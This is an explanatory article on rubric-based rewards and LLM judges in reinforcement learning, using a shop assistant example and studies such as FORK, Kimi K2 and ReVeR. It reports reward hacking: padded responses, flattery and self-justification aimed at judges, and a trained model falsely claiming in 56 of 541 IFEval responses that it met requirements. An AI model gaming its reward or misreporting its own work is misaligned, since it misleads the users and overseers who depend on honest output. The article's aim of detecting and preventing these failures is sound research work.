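GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, so the win rates may partly measure how well the criteria captured GPT-4.1's preferences. The researchers chose this setup to avoid a mismatch between the two roles. HealthBench is a partial check because clinicians wrote its criteria, and the score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

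The shop could use the same method with a fixed set. It would ask an experienced employee which of two replies that score 5 on every criterion is better, and why. If the employee prefers one because it mentions that the customer needs her order number at the branch, the shop can add that detail to the top anchor for helpfulness.

### When every response passes

A criterion gives no training signal if every response in the group passes it or every response fails it. It adds the same amount to every score, so the advantages don't change.

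For a yes/no criterion with pass rate $p$, two responses get different results with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

Two randomly chosen responses get different results on a criterion 50% of the time when half the responses pass, but only 9.5% of the time when 95% pass. In groups of 16, all the responses pass in 44% of groups when the pass rate is 95%, and in 85% when it is 99%. Zhang and colleagues accordingly suggest, in their instructions for writing rubrics, that a model should fail about half the criteria.

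Saturation, when nearly all responses get the top score on a criterion, also gives the other criteria more influence. Suppose accuracy and helpfulness scores differ among the shop's replies early in training, but later every reply gets 5 on both. Differences in reward then come only from clarity, and because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences in layout affect training as much as large ones would. At this stage, the average reward may rise only because the replies have more bullet points.

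One remedy is to replace the saturated criterion with a harder one or add a higher level to its scale. Another is to train on harder prompts, so that the same criterion separates responses again. The shop should keep a saturated accuracy criterion as a gate and use other criteria to distinguish between good replies. If it deleted the accuracy criterion, the assistant could start making false promises again because nothing would penalise them.

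### Penalising what a response shouldn't contain

Most per-prompt rubrics list what a response should include. In RubricHub, a large collection for this kind of training, 90.2% of criteria require something to be present and 8.6% require something to be absent. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material.

Ryu and colleagues describe the usual reward as recall, the weighted share of criteria that a response covers. They add precision, the share of its sentences that are both needed and true:

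$$\text{Prec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences, $N_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is needed, and $C_i$ is 1 if it is factually correct. The reward, called FORK, is the weighted harmonic mean

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}}$$

where Rec is recall and a $\beta$ above 1 gives it more weight. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty above.)

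To decide which sentences are needed, the method gives each criterion one point of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. The grader sets a minimum credit for a sentence to count as needed. Suppose a reply about the headphones has six true sentences. Two say she can't return the headphones, one mentions the free repair, one explains how to start it, one gives the rule for sale items and one describes the shop's history. The first two sentences get half a point each, the next two get one point each, and the last two get nothing. With a minimum of 0.5, four of the six sentences are needed, so precision is 0.67. Recall is 1 because the reply covers all three points on the checklist, and with $\beta = 1$ the reward is 0.8. Deleting the last two sentences would raise the reward to 1 without changing recall.

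If the minimum is above 0.5, the credit rule counts both repeated sentences as unnecessary, even though the reply needs one of them. The method also discards greetings and headings before counting, so precision doesn't directly penalise decorative formatting.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts. GPT-5.4 graded the responses produced after training and compared them with the untrained model's responses. "Overall preference" in the table means the reward came from a judge comparing each response with one from the untrained model.

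| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length compared with the untrained model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Recall, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Training on recall alone made responses more complete but nearly four times as long, and the judge preferred the untrained model's responses about 97% of the time. On HealthBench, recall was almost the same with recall alone and with FORK (25.9% and 25.2%), but the win rate was 7.1% with recall alone and 74.1% with FORK.

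In the third row, adding two general criteria to the long checklist, that every part of the response be necessary and every claim be correct, hardly improved the win rate. They were two items in a long weighted sum, so a model could fail both and make up the points by covering more of the list. FORK judges the same two qualities sentence by sentence and combines precision and recall with a harmonic mean, so high recall can't make up for very low precision. A simple average worked less well. Recall fell to 26.2%, probably because the model could score well with a short, safe response.

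These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues also tested a variant of FORK with precision criteria written for each prompt before training. The variant's win rate was 20.7% under the main judge prompt and 88.6% under another. FORK easily beat the variant under the main judge prompt but scored slightly lower than it, at 84.8%, under the other. The variant's responses were almost twice as long as FORK's, so the two judge prompts may treat length differently. No people judged the responses, so it's unclear which judge prompt is closer to what readers want. The evidence that training on recall alone produces padding is stronger, because the increase in length can be measured without a judge.

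### What Kimi K2's developers banned

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used general criteria as a reward in training Kimi K2, a large open model it released in 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, describes a training stage in which the model compares pairs of its own responses using three general criteria: clarity and relevance; conversational fluency and engagement; and objective, grounded interaction. The clarity criterion favours concise replies and discourages long lists. Accuracy isn't one of the three criteria. The report also describes a separate judge model that checks sentence by sentence whether the supplied context supports a response.

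The developers added two rules to prevent reward hacking, which is earning a high reward without doing the task well. A response must not open with praise for the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how it has met the request. Both rules target text that can impress a judge but doesn't help the reader.

The developers also acknowledge in the report that, as a side effect, the criteria may favour confident, assertive responses even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. They attribute this partly to rules that discourage disclaimers and hedging, and partly to the preference for one clear answer. A phrase such as "I might be wrong" can be empty politeness, but it can also accurately convey uncertainty.

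The shop could create the same problem. If customers complain that replies are vague, it might tell the judge to penalise phrases like "it depends". The assistant would then have an incentive to promise a refund date even when the bank controls the timing. A safer criterion would penalise uncertainty only when the policy gives a definite answer, and penalise certainty when it doesn't.

### Judges that can run programs

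A rule against self-justification helps, but a judge that can check a response's claims about itself doesn't have to rely on them. Liu and Wang (2026) built such a judge, ReVeR, in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. It scores one response at a time and can run Python programs to count words, check formats or do arithmetic. Its criteria are either hard rules or principles, and a response that satisfies more hard rules always gets the higher score.

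One prompt asks for a response that contains the letter p at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. ReVeR counted the p's with a program and preferred the correct response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a judge that compares two responses by reading them, had nearly the same rule but preferred the wrong response in all three repeats, whichever response came first.

Liu and Wang then used several judges to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The model trained with Rubric-ARM gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, where another model judges the responses, but only 2.5 points after a correction for style. On IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow instructions, the model's average score fell from 77.0 to 73.8. It had instead learned to claim success, stating in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses that it had met the requirements, compared with one response from the untrained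 model and at most two from each model trained with ReVeR.

Tools may not be the whole explanation. Rubric-RM, another judge that compares pairs by reading, also produced just one such claim. It was less accurate than Rubric-ARM on preference benchmarks (63.9% against 66.3%) but worked better as a reward. So a judge's benchmark accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a reward.

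A similar problem arose when Liu and Wang trained the model that writes ReVeR's criteria by rewarding criteria that picked the preferred response. Average preference accuracy rose by one point, to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts the match with expert-written criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model wrote fewer explicit requirements, such as that the response be entirely in Spanish, and more criteria about general qualities such as accuracy. The general criteria helped break ties, but the explicit ones were closer to what the experts wanted.

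ReVeR's programs check the form of a response but not its facts. With the policy in its prompt, the shop's judge could also use a program to check dates. The program can confirm that day 40 is past a 30-day deadline and flag a response that mentions "60 days" when that figure appears nowhere in the policy. It can't easily tell whether the customer's headphones count as a sale item, so the judge still has to read the order details. For questions with no supplied document, the judge can check facts with a search tool, provided it looks for reliable sources and doesn't accept the first page that agrees with the response.

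### Judges that favour their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give too high a score to text from its own model or a closely related one. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal, Rei and Martins that found self-preference in grading with rubrics, so written criteria don't necessarily prevent it.

The effect of a judge's bias toward its own company's models depends on where the responses come from. If a shop compares assistants from two companies and one of them also made the judge, an extra half point for that company's assistant could decide the result. In GRPO, all the responses in a group come from the same model, so adding half a point to every response raises the group's average by half a point and doesn't change the advantages.

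The bias matters in training if it varies within the group. A judge may give the largest bonus to the responses that read most like its own, and training would then make the assistant write more like the judge. Kimi K2 is an extreme case because the same model writes and compares the responses. Its developers try to keep the judge's standards grounded by also training the judge on tasks with checkable answers.

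A developer can reduce the risk by using one judge for the reward and a judge from another company for evaluation. Ryu and colleagues used a Qwen model as the training judge and GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. Both judges may still favor polished or long text, so using two judges doesn't replace human grades.

### Checking each criterion with people during training

The average reward nearly always rises during training, so a rise doesn't show that the replies are improving. To check, the team training the model needs human grades on each criterion at regular intervals, along with automatic counts of the shortcuts the model is likely to use to raise its reward.

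| Criterion | What a program can count | What a person should check |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | headings, bullet points and bold text | whether the reply is still easy to follow with the formatting removed |
| Helpfulness | length, compliments and claims to have answered the question | what the customer could do after reading the reply |
| Accuracy | numbers that aren't in the policy, and words like "guarantee" | whether the policy backs each claim |
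| Relevance | phrases copied from the question | which sentences the customer could do without |

At each checkpoint, a saved version of the model, the assistant answers the same 100 questions, which the shop keeps out of training. People grade the replies without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. For criterion $i$ at checkpoint $t$, the useful figure is

$$\text{gap}_i(t) = \text{judge's average}_i(t) - \text{people's average}_i(t)$$

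A growing gap between the judge's scores and human scores suggests that the assistant is learning to satisfy the judge rather than people, whereas a steady gap only means that the judge is stricter or more lenient than they are. Suppose the judge's average for clarity rises from 4.1 to 4.7 while the human average falls from 3.9 to 3.6, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 1.1. If the difference between the judge's score and a person's score on a single reply has a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error for a change in the gap is roughly 0.3 with 100 replies at each checkpoint. The increase of 0.9 is therefore too large to attribute to chance.

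People should also grade some of the replies with the highest rewards, because training makes such replies more common and a random sample may contain few of them. The shop should report these grades separately, since choosing replies by the judge's scores favors those it mistakenly scored too high, which widens the gap between its scores and people's grades.

When the gap between the judge's scores and people's ratings grows, the team should pause training and read the replies on which they disagree most. It can then repair the criterion, test the new version on saved replies, and resume from the last checkpoint before the gap widened. Continuing from the latest checkpoint would mean having to train the assistant out of a habit it learned under the old criterion. The final checkpoint also may not be the best one to release. In Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, some models performed best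 early on, so keeping only the last checkpoint would have meant losing the better version.
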